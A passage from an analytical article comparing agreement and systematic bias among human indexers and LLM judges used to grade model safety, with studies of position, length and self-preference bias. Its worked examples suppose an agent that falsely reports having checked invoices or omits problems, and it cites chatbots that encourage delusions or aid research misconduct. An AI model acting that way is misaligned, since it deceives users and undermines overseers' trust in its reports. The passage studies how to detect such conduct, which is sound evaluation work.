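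If the developers don't want to choose between the rules, they can publish a range. Nakamura and colleagues propose calculating a rate twice, once counting every open case as negative and once counting them all as positive. With 14 clearly sycophantic replies and 10 open cases out of 200, the rate would be between 7 and 12 percent. They recommend treating a case as open whenever researchers can't rule out another defensible label. Wrongly including a case only makes the range wider than necessary, whereas missing one can make it too narrow.

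## Which labels graders disagree about, and what reduces it

Graders usually disagree more about some labels than others. Some of the best evidence comes from the US National Library of Medicine, whose staff accidentally indexed some journal issues twice for MEDLINE, its database of medical articles. In *Indexing consistency in MEDLINE*, Funk and Reid (1983) found 760 articles that had been indexed twice, from 42 issues, and compared each pair of records using Hooper's measure. *12 years on*, which compares the library's indexing program with human indexers, breaks down Funk and Reid's results by type of heading.

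| Type of heading | Two people, 1983 | Program and a person, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Check tags (species, sex, age group and so on) | 74.7% | 62.0% |
| Places | 56.6% | 41.5% |
| Other main headings | 48.2% | 35.2% |
| All of these together | 55.4% | 40.9% |

The combined figure of 55.4 percent greatly understates consistency on check tags and overstates it on the headings for what an article is about. The program's figures are lower, but they follow the same order and drop by almost the same amount, about 27 points from highest to lowest. The difficulty therefore seems to lie mostly in the labels, whether a person or the program assigns them. But this evidence is weakened by the program having learned to assign some check tags from people's past indexing.

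As with the duplicates that Leininger studied, the indexers were doing their ordinary work under the same rules and didn't know anyone would compare it. People who know they are in a study may take more care. According to Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva, the indexers in two older studies did know. *12 years on* reports consistency of 46.1 and 48.2 percent for all headings together in those studies, so knowing does not seem to have made the indexers more consistent. However, one of the studies used only 16 articles and the other 100. The main weakness of the accidental sample is that nobody chose it to be representative. Its 760 articles came from only 42 issues, so they are less varied than the same number of articles from more issues would be.

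### Main points and details

Funk and Reid found that indexers were more consistent about an article's central concepts than about peripheral ones. Consistency fell when indexers attached a subheading to a main heading, as in "Lung/abnormalities", because a match then required agreement on both parts. Indexers agreed more on subheadings when the comparison ignored which heading each subheading was attached to.

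An article's length, its language and the priority the library gave its journal made no difference to how much indexers disagreed. This suggests that most disagreements arose after reading, when the indexers decided which topics deserved a heading and which heading to use. If the indexers had been failing to understand the text, they would probably have disagreed more about long or foreign-language articles.

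Subject matter did make a difference. Headings for anatomy, organisms, and chemicals and drugs were unusually common in articles with high consistency, while headings for techniques, psychology, the physical sciences and health care were more common than usual in articles with low consistency. One possible reason is that an article about a mouse's liver names both the mouse and the liver, whereas an indexer may have to infer that an article is about the quality of health care. That explanation doesn't fit the physical sciences very well, since their vocabulary isn't vague.

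A later experiment, which compared indexers' headings with a program's suggestions, found the same gap between central and peripheral topics. In the National Library of Medicine's *A MEDLINE Indexing Experiment Using Terms Suggested by MTI* (2002), ten indexers could consult a list of about 25 suggested headings for each of 272 articles. The lists contained 81 percent (814 of 1,001) of the headings that the indexers marked as main points, but only 45 percent of their other headings. The indexers may have copied some of the matching headings from the lists.

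### Vocabulary and the number of terms

Indexers agree less when they have more terms to choose from, as Golub and colleagues reported. In *Indexing consistency in Information Science Abstracts*, Sievert and Andrews (1991) found the same pattern within a single database, again using accidental duplicates. Consistency was highest for terms from a small controlled vocabulary and lowest for "identifiers", which indexers could also take from ordinary language.

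Almost half of the pairs of records matched completely and almost half did not match at all, so the average would be near 50 percent even though hardly any pair had that level of agreement. This was probably because the database allowed only one main heading and one or two subheadings per document, which left little room for partial agreement.

Two indexers can also agree about a concept but use different terms for it. Iivonen found clear differences in consistency between comparisons of terms, concepts and aspects of the subject. The remedy depends on the kind of disagreement. If two indexers call the same thing "labour disputes" and "industrial action", the publisher of the vocabulary can make one term point to the other. If they disagree about whether the topic deserves a heading at all, they need a clearer policy on exhaustivity.

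The effect of exhaustivity on consistency is disputed. In Sievert and Andrews's data, consistency appeared to fall as indexers assigned more terms. Hughes and Rafferty (2011), in *Inter-indexer consistency in graphic materials indexing at the National Library of Wales*, found the opposite tendency. Their indexers assigned an average of 3.8 terms to each picture, and consistency ranged from 10.8 to 48.0 percent.

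Both findings could be right. Suppose a paper has one obvious heading, which every indexer uses, and 20 reasonable minor headings, from which each indexer picks at random. If two indexers assign k terms each, they will share on average:

shared terms = 1 + (k − 1)²/20

Putting this into Hooper's formula gives approximate figures for consistency.

| Terms per indexer | Consistency |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
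| 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 11 | 38% |
| 16 | 62% |

Consistency falls at first because the indexers agree on the obvious heading and little else. It then rises as they use up the minor headings and have few left to choose that the others haven't chosen. The documents that Sievert and Andrews studied had two or three terms each, the range in which the table shows the steepest fall. A picture may have no obvious main heading. An indexer describing a photograph of a harbour could start with the boats, the nets, the quay or the fishermen. Without a shared first choice, consistency in this model rises from the start.

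Differences in list length may also have contributed to the Welsh result. The least exhaustive indexer averaged 2.5 terms per picture and the most exhaustive 4.7. For two lists of those lengths, Hooper's measure can't exceed 53 percent, even if every term on the shorter list also appears on the longer one. Hughes and Rafferty describe their study as small, and it covers a single institution, so it doesn't establish a general rule.

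### Thesauri, definitions and training

Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva tested something close to the links, notes and training that Svenonius and McGarry recommended. They built three versions of an information science vocabulary from the same 1,436 permitted terms. The first was a plain list that redirected indexers from synonyms to the permitted term. The second was a standard thesaurus, which also showed broader, narrower and related terms, and the third was the same thesaurus with a definition for every term. Fifty-four students and nine professional indexers then each used one version to index three abstracts.

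| | Plain list | Thesaurus | Thesaurus with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 34.2% | 26.5% | 31.9% |
| Professionals | 55.7% | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Published average | 39.5% | 27.7% | 29.8% |

The plain list produced the highest consistency, but the published average overstates its lead because it gives the professionals a quarter of the weight, though they were only a seventh of the participants. Only three professionals used each version, so there were only three pairs to compare. Among the students, the list was only slightly ahead of the thesaurus with definitions. The choice of abstract mattered more than this difference. Fourth-year students using the plain list were 59 percent consistent on one abstract and about 30 percent on each of the other two.

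Professionals were considerably more consistent than students when they used the plain list, but less consistent when they had the definitions. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva suggest that the definitions may have led indexers to choose terms by their stated meaning instead of by what they already assumed the terms meant. If so, the professionals may have agreed more on the plain list because they shared the same assumptions. The definitions might then have made their choices more accurate but less consistent, though nobody assessed accuracy.

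In an earlier experiment that Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva describe, Michèle Hudon also found that adding definitions to a thesaurus did not make novices more consistent overall. Definitions made them more consistent on the main term for seven of twelve documents, and adding definitions while removing the links between terms did so for eight. Twelve coin tosses would give eight or more heads about one time in five, so neither result is strong evidence that these changes help.

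### Suggestions from a program

Machine suggestions have a more obvious effect on consistency. *The HIVE Impact* (White, Willis and Greenberg, 2012) describes an experiment in which 31 librarians, programmers and other information professionals first gave scientific records their own keywords. A program called HIVE then suggested terms from several controlled vocabularies, and the participants marked which were relevant. *HIVEing* (White, Willis and Greenberg, 2014) reported that consistency increased by 22 percent on Rolling's measure and 25 percent on Hooper's.

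These are probably relative increases. For Hooper's measure to gain more percentage points than Rolling's, initial consistency would have to be above 50 percent, which is unlikely for keywords that people made up themselves. A relative increase of this size would raise consistency on Rolling's measure from 20 percent to about 24 percent.

Participants in the experiment switched from free keywords to controlled terms and began choosing from a list at the same time. Either change could have raised consistency without improving anyone's judgment. Suppose a program shows three more terms to the two indexers from the earlier example, who assigned five and eight terms with four in common, and both accept all three. Hooper's measure rises from 44 percent to 58 percent (7/12), whether the new terms are good or bad. White and colleagues caution that consistency alone is not a measure of quality.

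Indexers reject bad suggestions, at least when they are experienced and the suggestions are bad enough. Aronson, Marcetich and Port (1997), in *A MEDLINE Indexing Experiment Using Terms Suggested by MetaMap*, put a program's suggestions into the records of 54 articles before six experienced indexers began work. The program suggested gonorrhea for articles about drug dosages, because its dictionary listed "dose" as a synonym. For a study of heart rate it suggested multiple sclerosis, probably because the abstract gave times in milliseconds, or "ms". The indexers removed such terms and compared the job to revising the work of a poor novice.

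Even so, their final terms matched the program's suggestions unusually well. Average precision, which is high when the accepted terms are near the top of the program's list, was 74.2 percent, compared with the usual 60 percent or less. The indexers may have left in passable terms that they wouldn't have thought of themselves. There was no control group, so these articles may also have suited the program. One indexer warned that the suggestions could be "a potential disaster for an indexer going very quickly".

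In the library's 2002 experiment, indexers had to open the list and pick terms from it, so they no longer accepted the program's choices by default. They reported that the list gave them a new idea for only 5 percent of articles. But one admitted to considering terms they wouldn't ordinarily have used, so suggestions could lead indexers to choose more similar terms without choosing better ones.

By 2014, indexers were consulting the program for 62 percent of articles. Its agreement with them, measured by the same formula as Rolling's, had risen from 0.38 in 2007 to 0.58. *12 years on* argues that the comparison is fair because indexers use the suggestions at their own discretion, but suggestions can influence indexers who are free to ignore them. A competition in which other teams' programs indexed the same articles provides a better defence. In its last round, in 2014, the winning program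 scored 0.63 and the library's scored 0.59, although the indexers had presumably never seen the winner's suggestions. Copying therefore can't be the main reason for the library program's score, unless the winner had learned from older records that already contained copied terms.

In 2021 the library announced that it would fully automate MEDLINE indexing by mid-2022 (Chen, Bullard and Giustini, 2023, *Automated indexing using NLM's Medical Text Indexer (MTI) compared to human indexing*). When one program indexes everything, there is no second indexer to disagree with it. But Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*, found that the program's headings represented the main concepts in only 53 percent of the records they checked from early 2023.

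Researchers could test whether suggestions improve indexers' judgment or are merely copied by giving two groups different suggestions for the same documents. Consistency should rise mainly within each group if indexers are copying, but also between the groups if their judgment has improved. The same test would work for model judges that receive a draft verdict or another judge's reasoning along with the transcript.

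### Which criteria divide model judges

Agreement among model judges also depends on what they are judging. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, studied how chatbots reply to users who show signs of psychosis. They rewrote 16 published case descriptions as messages from a user and collected replies from four models. Two people answered seven yes/no questions about each of the 64 replies. Their overall agreement was a kappa of 0.80, and they settled their differences by discussion. Three model judges answered the same questions.

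Kappa with the agreed human labels was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi K2. A jury taking the majority verdict of the three scored 0.74, no better than Gemini alone. The jury's kappa varied by criterion, from 0.97 for whether the reply failed to suggest professional help to 0.34 for whether it embellished the user's delusion. With only 64 replies, the 0.34 is uncertain by at least 0.2 in either direction, but the gap between the two criteria is still wide.

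A developer who saw only the overall score of 0.74 might trust the jury to identify which chatbot embellishes delusions most, although the jury scored lowest on that criterion. Checking for a referral is like assigning a check tag, because a reply either contains a referral or doesn't. Reese and colleagues attribute the low score for embellishment to how abstract the idea is. The wording probably contributed too, since the criterion covers encouraging a delusion, giving advice in line with it, embellishing it and expanding on it. For example, if a user believes that the neighbours are sending signals through the wall, a chatbot might suggest sleeping in another room. One judge could count that as advice in line with the delusion, while another could see it as a harmless way to get some sleep.

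### Which items divide them

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) kept the labels much the same and varied the request. It used 270 scenarios to test whether 16 models would help with research misconduct, such as filling in results from an experiment that stopped early. Each scenario had four versions that asked for misconduct, some more openly than others, and a benign version that asked for honest help. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each reply complied or refused, and three people labelled a sample of about 200 replies per version.

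| Version of the request | Raw agreement between judges | Kappa between judges | Kappa between GPT-5.5 and the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 96.3% | 0.875 | 0.616 |
| Overt | 96.9% | 0.937 | 0.858 |
| Covert | 92.4% | 0.846 | 0.545 |
| Most covert | 96.7% | 0.919 | 0.910 |
| Benign | 99.0% | 0.820 | 0.870 |
| All | 96.3% | 0.942 | 0.857 |

The overall kappa between the judges is 0.942, which is higher than the kappa for any of the five versions (their average is 0.88). This is probably because the judges used one pair of labels for misconduct requests ("compliance" and "refusal") and another for benign ones ("helpful compliance" and "false refusal"). Pooling the versions treats this as a choice among four labels, although the judges never had to decide which pair applied. With four labels, the published refusal rates imply an expected agreement by chance of about 36 percent,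 and (0.963 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36) gives the published 0.942.

The benign version has the lowest kappa between judges but the highest raw agreement. The low kappa is an effect of prevalence, because false refusals were rare (about 3 percent), and doesn't mean the judges found benign requests difficult. The fall in kappa on covert requests is more serious because raw agreement fell too. On those requests, each judge matched the human majority on only about 77 percent of replies, while any two people agreed on about 85 percent. The judges' 92 percent agreement with each other therefore overstates how well they applied people's standard.

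The difficulty of labeling these replies probably depended on what the request asked for rather than how covert it was, since agreement was high again on the most covert requests. Meguimtsop and colleagues wrote the most overt versions and the covert versions by hand, and these tend to ask whether something is acceptable or how to do it. A model then rewrote them as requests for a finished product, such as a row for a results table, to produce the overt and most covert versions. All three people agreed on 93 to 94 percent of replies to the rewritten requests, but only 77 to 80 percent of replies to the handwritten ones. A reply either supplies an invented row or doesn't, but advice on how to write up an unfinished experiment can be partly honest and partly misleading.

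The agreement figures also leave out replies that a judge failed to label. Claude Opus 4.7 returned no valid label for 4.5 percent of all replies and 7 percent of replies to the most covert requests. If the omitted replies were harder to label than average, the judges would have agreed less on the full set.

### Rewriting the rubric

The obvious way to improve agreement on a criterion like embellishment is to reword it. Reese and colleagues tried their criteria on three spare cases first and rewrote the ones on which people agreed poorly. Because they used the final wording on different cases, the two rounds don't show how much the rewriting helped. They also suggest that an earlier study of mental-health judging found very little agreement because it used a ten-point scale and broad criteria. That may be true, but their own study also used a different topic and different judges, so comparing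 the two studies can't isolate the effect of the scale or the criteria.

Nakamura and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of wording by relabelling the same political texts under clearer rules. Agreement among people rose, though practice may explain part of the gain. A model with no memory of the first round can't benefit from practice, but its agreement with people can still change because new rules change both its labels and the human ones.

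A cleaner test would run the same judges on the same transcripts with both rubrics and compare the results with facts that don't depend on either rubric. Suppose developers plant misleading reports in 20 of 100 transcripts of agents like the one that checked the invoices. In 12 the agent claims to have done work that it didn't do, and in eight it leaves out a problem that the user needed to know. With the question "Did the agent deceive the user?", two judges agree on 85 transcripts, and each flags 15 of the 20 misleading ones. The developers replace it with "Did the agent claim to have done something that its log shows it did not do?" The judges now agree on all 100 transcripts, but each flags only the 12 false claims, so the detection rate falls from 75 to 60 percent.

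The new question is still worth keeping because it gets reliable answers about false claims. The developers could add a separate question about omissions and publish the agreement and detection rate for each question. Judges would probably agree less about omissions, since they have to decide what the user needed to know.

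## Systematic biases in labelling

With the reworded question, the two judges agreed on every transcript and both missed all eight omissions. Errors that all push labels in the same direction are systematic bias, and they don't average out. A single agreement figure can't reveal them, because a false alarm and a miss each count as one disagreement.

Suppose people read 200 transcripts and label 40 of them deceptive. Two judges then label the same transcripts, and the developers treat the human labels as the gold standard.

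| | People: deceptive | People: not deceptive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A flags | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Judge A does not flag | 10 | 150 | 160 |

| | People: deceptive | People: not deceptive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge B flags | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Judge B does not flag | 0 | 140 | 140 |

Both judges agree with the human labellers on 180 of the 200 transcripts, or 90 percent. Judge A makes ten false alarms and ten misses, while judge B makes 20 false alarms and no misses. Neither the agreement rate nor kappa reveals judge B's bias towards false alarms. Kappa is actually slightly higher for judge B (0.74) than for judge A (0.69).

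Comparing how often each grader used the label reveals the difference at once. People flagged 40 transcripts, judge A flagged 40, and judge B flagged 60. The transcripts that both sides flagged are in both counts, so they cancel:

judge's flags − people's flags = false alarms − misses

Judge A's gap is zero, but it made as many mistakes as judge B, so developers need both the agreement figure and the gap. They can also check whether a gap could be due to chance. If judge B had no bias, each of its 20 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 20 going the same way would be about one in 500,000.

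A real judge in *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a method for making audio models refuse harmful requests, produced a table much like judge B's. People labelled 500 responses safe or unsafe without knowing the judge's labels. The judge agreed with them on 90.8 percent, which works out to a kappa of 0.81. But in 43 of the 46 disagreements, the judge called a response unsafe that people considered safe. It labelled 45 percent of the responses unsafe, compared with 37 percent for people.

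### Lancaster's four errors

Indexing researchers sort errors by kind as well as counting them. Golub and colleagues take a list of four kinds of error from a textbook by F. W. Lancaster. The table applies this list to the trial of glasses and falls and to the invoice agent.

| Lancaster's error | An indexer's version | A judge's version |
|---|---|---|
| Too many or too few terms | Adds a heading for the short table of costs, though the policy covers only main topics | Flags the agent's untidy log, though the rubric covers only serious misconduct |
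| Wrong specificity | Uses "aged" where "aged, 80 and over" fits | Chooses "poor work" where the rubric offers "false claim of completed work" |
| Omission of an important subject | Gives no heading for falls | Notes the unchecked invoices but not the false report |
| Plainly incorrect term | Adds a heading for horse racing | Labels the agent's behaviour as theft |

The comparison with indexing works well when a rubric resembles an index vocabulary, with many labels of which several can apply. It mostly fails when the rubric consists of a single yes/no question, because the grader can't assign too many labels or choose a broad label over a narrower one. Omitting a label and assigning an incorrect one also both reduce to a wrong answer, either "no" instead of "yes" or the reverse.

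A judge that may choose only one label can't make the indexer's fourth error in quite the same way, even when there are many labels to choose from. An indexer who wrongly adds "horse racing" to the trial of glasses may still have included "falls" and "eyeglasses", but a judge that wrongly chooses "theft" has left out the correct label.

The first error is difficult to carry over for a different reason. Whether something counts as this error depends on the exhaustivity policy, and rubrics often have no equivalent rule on how minor a fault can be and still count. Without such a rule, a judge that flags every small overstatement may be applying the rubric strictly.

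### Errors in automated MEDLINE indexing

Lancaster's categories help describe what happened when a program took over the indexing of MEDLINE. Full automation began in April 2022, according to *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*, a case study of the program's wrong headings. The National Library of Medicine had announced the change in *MEDLINE 2022 Initiative* (2021), which gave human indexers a significant role in checking quality.

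Amar-Zifkin and colleagues found that the program's headings represented the main concepts in only 53 percent of records, and they also classified its failures. Two medical librarians independently listed the main concepts of each of 711 articles from its title and abstract before looking at the headings. In 43.2 percent of the records, the headings left out a significant concept. For example, an article about a teaching video on chronic hives in children had no heading for education. In 9.6 percent, a heading was too general, and in 2.4 percent, the program had attached a subheading to the wrong heading.

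The librarians also found clearly wrong headings, but didn't count them systematically because these rarely hide a relevant article from a searcher. So the figures can't show whether omissions were more common than wrong headings.

The 43.2 percent figure may partly reflect differences over exhaustivity. The librarians were not trained indexers, and nobody checked whether the two who read each record had listed the same concepts. The study also had no human-indexed records for comparison. Funk and Reid's indexers agreed on fewer than half of their main headings, so human indexers might have failed this test fairly often too.

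The wrong headings give clearer evidence of systematic error. The article about hives received the heading "Copper", probably because it abbreviated chronic urticaria to CU. One about cauliflower-shaped warts received "Brassica", the genus that includes cauliflower. Another, on undernutrition among older adults in Ethiopia, received "Infant, Newborn". The program took headings from similar records, and MEDLINE had 275 records about undernutrition in Ethiopian infants but only 26 about older adults there.

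A tired indexer might make one of these mistakes once, but a program with fixed rules will probably repeat it whenever the same trigger appears. If the library ran the program again, it would assign the same wrong heading, so its intra-grader consistency would be perfect.

The library replaced this program in 2024 with one based on a neural network. Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025*, reviewed 64 publications on the successive versions. Rolling's measure of agreement with human indexing had reached 0.58 by 2014 and was 0.74 in 2024. But the new program still gave the heading for apples to 135 of 1,705 records that used "apple" figuratively or as part of a name. People still review about a third of the records.

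An overall score can also rise while a bias toward one heading remains. Giustini and colleagues report that an earlier version tended to favour the check tag for male over the one for female. They cite the pilot study by Chen and colleagues, which covered only twenty records, so the size of this bias is very uncertain. A researcher could measure it by comparing how often people and the program use each tag, as with judges A and B.

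Biases of this kind can pass from one program to the next. The new program was trained on records dated 2007 to 2022, and an earlier version was already indexing 40 percent of MEDLINE's journals by 2021. Unless the library removed those records from the training data, the new program was also trained on some of the earlier version's mistakes.

### Strict and generous graders

People can have stable habits of strictness too. The two specialists who evaluated EUROVOC terms for Pouliquen and colleagues seem to have differed in strictness. The Spanish evaluator accepted more terms per text than the English one and rejected fewer of the terms that human indexers had assigned. Pouliquen and colleagues attribute this difference partly to "generosity", which is plausible because the difference appeared in both comparisons. However, the evaluators read different texts in different languages, so the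 Spanish terms may have been better. Both evaluators would have to judge the same texts to settle this.

A grader's labels can also depend on the stated source of a text. In an earlier experiment, ten people labelled 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers randomly attached the name of one of four parties, or no name, to each statement. People labelled statements more positively when they carried the Greens' name and more negatively when they carried the far-right Freedom Party's name. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) repeated the experiment with four models. The models' labels shifted in the same directions, but they also shifted with the names of the two centrist parties, which had made no detectable difference to people's labels.

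The effect was probably stronger for the models than for people. In comparable analyses, the Greens' name raised the probability of a positive label by 22 percentage points for people and about 46 for models. But a more conservative analysis found an effect of 14 points for the models, so the size of the difference is uncertain. All four models tested are now old.

The experiment exposed this bias by changing only the party's name. Comparing the models' labels with people's would not have revealed it, because both were biased in the same direction. Repeating the labelling would not have revealed it either, because the models were consistent with themselves over ten runs, with a Krippendorff's alpha mostly above 0.8 and close to 1 for the two Llama models.

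Whether the shift is an error depends on what the label is for. A promise of "modern" immigration policy is vague, and knowing which party made it helps a reader guess what it means. But if the label should describe only the statement itself, the party's name shouldn't affect it.

Leniency in a model judge resembles the evaluators' generosity, except that a safety judge decides whether something is bad enough to flag rather than whether a topic is important enough for an index term. When a rubric doesn't say where the threshold is, the judge uses its own. Developers can find that threshold by writing versions of the invoice transcript in which the agent checked 211, 200, 150, 40 and no invoices before reporting that all 212 matched. A lenient judge might flag only the last two, and a strict one might flag all five.

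Judges used for safety labels differ in the direction of their bias. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a judge's labels matched human labels on 87.6 percent of 900 machine-written texts. The judge labelled 58 texts hateful that people had not, and failed to flag 19 that people had labelled hateful. The errors also varied with the model that wrote the texts. Most mismatches on texts by OPT, an older model, were false alarms, while there were no mismatches on the 100 texts from GPT-5-nano or the 100 from GPT-OSS-20b.

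*UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether models' answers respect human rights, found that Grok, Gemini and the Arabic-focused model Fanar, when used as judges, missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. Another judge mostly made the opposite error. Fanar missed about fourteen violations for every false alarm with one prompt, and about twenty with another.

These ratios partly reflect how common violations are. If 900 of 1,000 answers were violations, a judge with a 10 percent error rate on both kinds of answer would make 90 misses and ten false alarms, a ratio of nine to one, despite favouring neither label. The change in Fanar's ratio is more informative, as it fell to about five to one when the prompt included worked examples. The examples seem to have changed its threshold for labelling an answer a violation, so a judge's leniency depends on both the judge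 and its prompt.

A safety filter can create another kind of one-sided error. One judge in *UDHRBench* refused to label some answers, disproportionately those that were violations. If developers drop such refusals from the results, the remaining answers will look safer than the full set.

Leniency can also vary by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges were generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence. *SARSteer* attributes its judge's false alarms to the topic of a response rather than its content. Both findings would fit a judge that reacts to alarming words. Such a judge could flag a reply that mentions a bomb while refusing to explain how to build one, and miss a reply that tells a pensioner to put all their savings into one company.

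### Answer order

Position bias is a grader's tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second in a pairwise comparison. It has no close counterpart in indexing, because indexers describe one document at a time. A likely mechanism is a slight preference for one position, which decides the verdict when the answers are hard to tell apart.

Results from Norman and colleagues fit this explanation. They presented each pair of answers in both orders and recorded how often the verdict changed. The average rate was 9.9 percent on MT-Bench and 17.3 percent on JudgeBench, which they consider harder. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 7.7 to 25.3 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, which chose the correct answer on about 96 percent of JudgeBench items, it fell from 3.8 to 2.2 percent.

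If a judge changes its verdict when two answers are swapped, order mattered, but changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Norman and colleagues therefore also measured each judge's overall preference for one position. Across both orders, a judge with no such preference should pick the answer shown first half the time, so they define position bias as the distance between one half and the share of times it actually does. Among 21 judges, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125, so models from the same company can differ greatly.

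Qwen 3 8B had the worst position bias and also the highest repeatability, 0.992 on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues call this combination the "consistency–bias paradox". The two are compatible, because a judge that always picked the first answer would have perfect repeatability and the largest possible position bias. Norman and colleagues recommend that developers check for position bias before treating high repeatability as a sign of reliability.

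The figure of 0.192 doesn't quite fit its definition. If every verdict picks one answer or the other, a verdict that stays the same when the answers are swapped gives each position one win, so only changed verdicts can favour a position overall. The bias is then at most half the share of verdicts that changed. Qwen's verdict changed on 18.9 percent of pairs, which would limit its bias to about 0.095.

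The published figure may be the difference between the two positions' shares of wins, which would double it, or ties may have affected it. A judge that declares many ties picks the first answer less than half the time even if it favours neither position. Still, a judge that changes its verdict on nearly a fifth of pairs when the answers are swapped has a serious problem, however the bias is defined.

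Norman and colleagues tested only one prompt template, on English text, and suppressed reasoning in models that normally reason before answering. They had predicted that three such models would have a position bias below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. The result doesn't show whether reasoning reduces position bias, because the models had little or no opportunity to reason.

Stronger judges tend to be less sensitive to the order of the responses they compare. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs. Reversing the order changed 32 percent of the verdicts of the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and 14.7 percent of those of MiniMax-M2.7. The correlation between accuracy and the rate of changed verdicts was −0.957. This correlation is partly automatic, because a judge that changes its verdict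 must be wrong in one of the two orders.

### Answer length

Long answers are often better because they contain more, and a judge may learn to reward length itself. One test for this length bias is to correlate the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, and concluded that length had become a much smaller practical concern than in 2023. They caution that the result comes from a single rubric and may not hold for others.

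Length mattered far more in a study of medical answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjustment for the model that wrote it and its position in the list. In simulated consultations with patients, the gain was between 1.66 and 3 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

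Longer answers may have scored higher because they were more complete, not because the judges rewarded length itself. Completeness was one of the five scoring criteria, and a longer answer might mention a drug interaction that a shorter one leaves out. A judge could also favour long answers and still show a correlation near zero between length and score, if the long answers in the test were otherwise slightly worse.

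Padding an answer with text that adds no information tests the effect of length separately from that of content. When Yang and colleagues did this, their measure of length bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax judges, which were stronger but still showed some bias. Ansari and colleagues describe a more direct test by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, in which some judges gave long medical answers high scores even when the answers belonged to unrelated questions.

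### A model's own answers

A model judge sometimes grades answers that it wrote itself, and if it prefers them, the preference may be justified. The simplest test, counting how often a judge picks its own answer, can't separate bias from quality. Ansari and colleagues instead compared how different judges ranked the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

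A positive result means the model ranked its own answer closer to first place than the other models did. All eight models had a positive result, and the average was 1.22 places. The table gives the published differences and the average ranks that the other published figures imply.

| Model | Rank from the other judges | Rank from itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
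| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

The differences don't rank the judges fairly by bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers first almost every time, but the other judges already placed them second on average, so its difference could hardly have been larger. The small difference for Qwen 3.8 27B might be noise. A judge that ranked answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average, so even a little randomness would lift an answer from seventh place. Randomness can't explain the results for the two GPT models, which moved their own answers from the middle of the list to near the top.

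Ansari and colleagues used ranks because scores also reflect a judge's strictness. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers above 93.7 percent of their competitors, although it scored them 0.75 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 5, than the other judges did. Its scores alone would make it seem biased against itself, but it must have scored the competing answers even more harshly.

Hiding the names of the models made little difference to self-preference. On 200 of the questions, it averaged 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. Removing the scoring criteria didn't help either, with an average of 1.26 places on 100 questions.

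The judges may have been responding to a familiar style. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this using perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. It compared a judge's own answers with other models' answers among the texts with the lowest perplexity for that judge. The ratio, which indicates self-preference when it is above 1, was 1.48 on a coding test and 1.03 on a medical one. Familiarity could therefore account for nearly all of the effect on the medical test, but not on the coding test.

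In the same study, self-preference was stronger when the judge classified the answer as its own, with a ratio of 1.88 on the coding test. This doesn't prove that recognising an answer causes the preference, because the same features of an answer could lead a judge both to prefer it and to classify it as its own.

A model may also prefer its own answer because it applies the same assumptions when it judges as when it answers. If it treats a certain dose as correct, it will recommend that dose and later reward answers that do the same. The other judges could be mistaken. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review, so their results establish that the judges differed but not who was right.

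Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of what earlier studies called self-preference was poor judging. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, so it will sometimes vote for its own wrong answer without favouring itself. To control for this, they took cases where the judge's own answer was inferior and replaced it with another model's inferior answer to the same question. They count only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

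On maths problems that it had got wrong, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own answer an average vote of 32.9 percent against a better one. It gave other models' wrong answers 37.6 percent, so it showed no sign of favouring itself. On a general knowledge test, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 65.4 percent and those of other models 42.1 percent. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 percent of the apparent self-preference remained after correcting for the votes given to other models' wrong answers.

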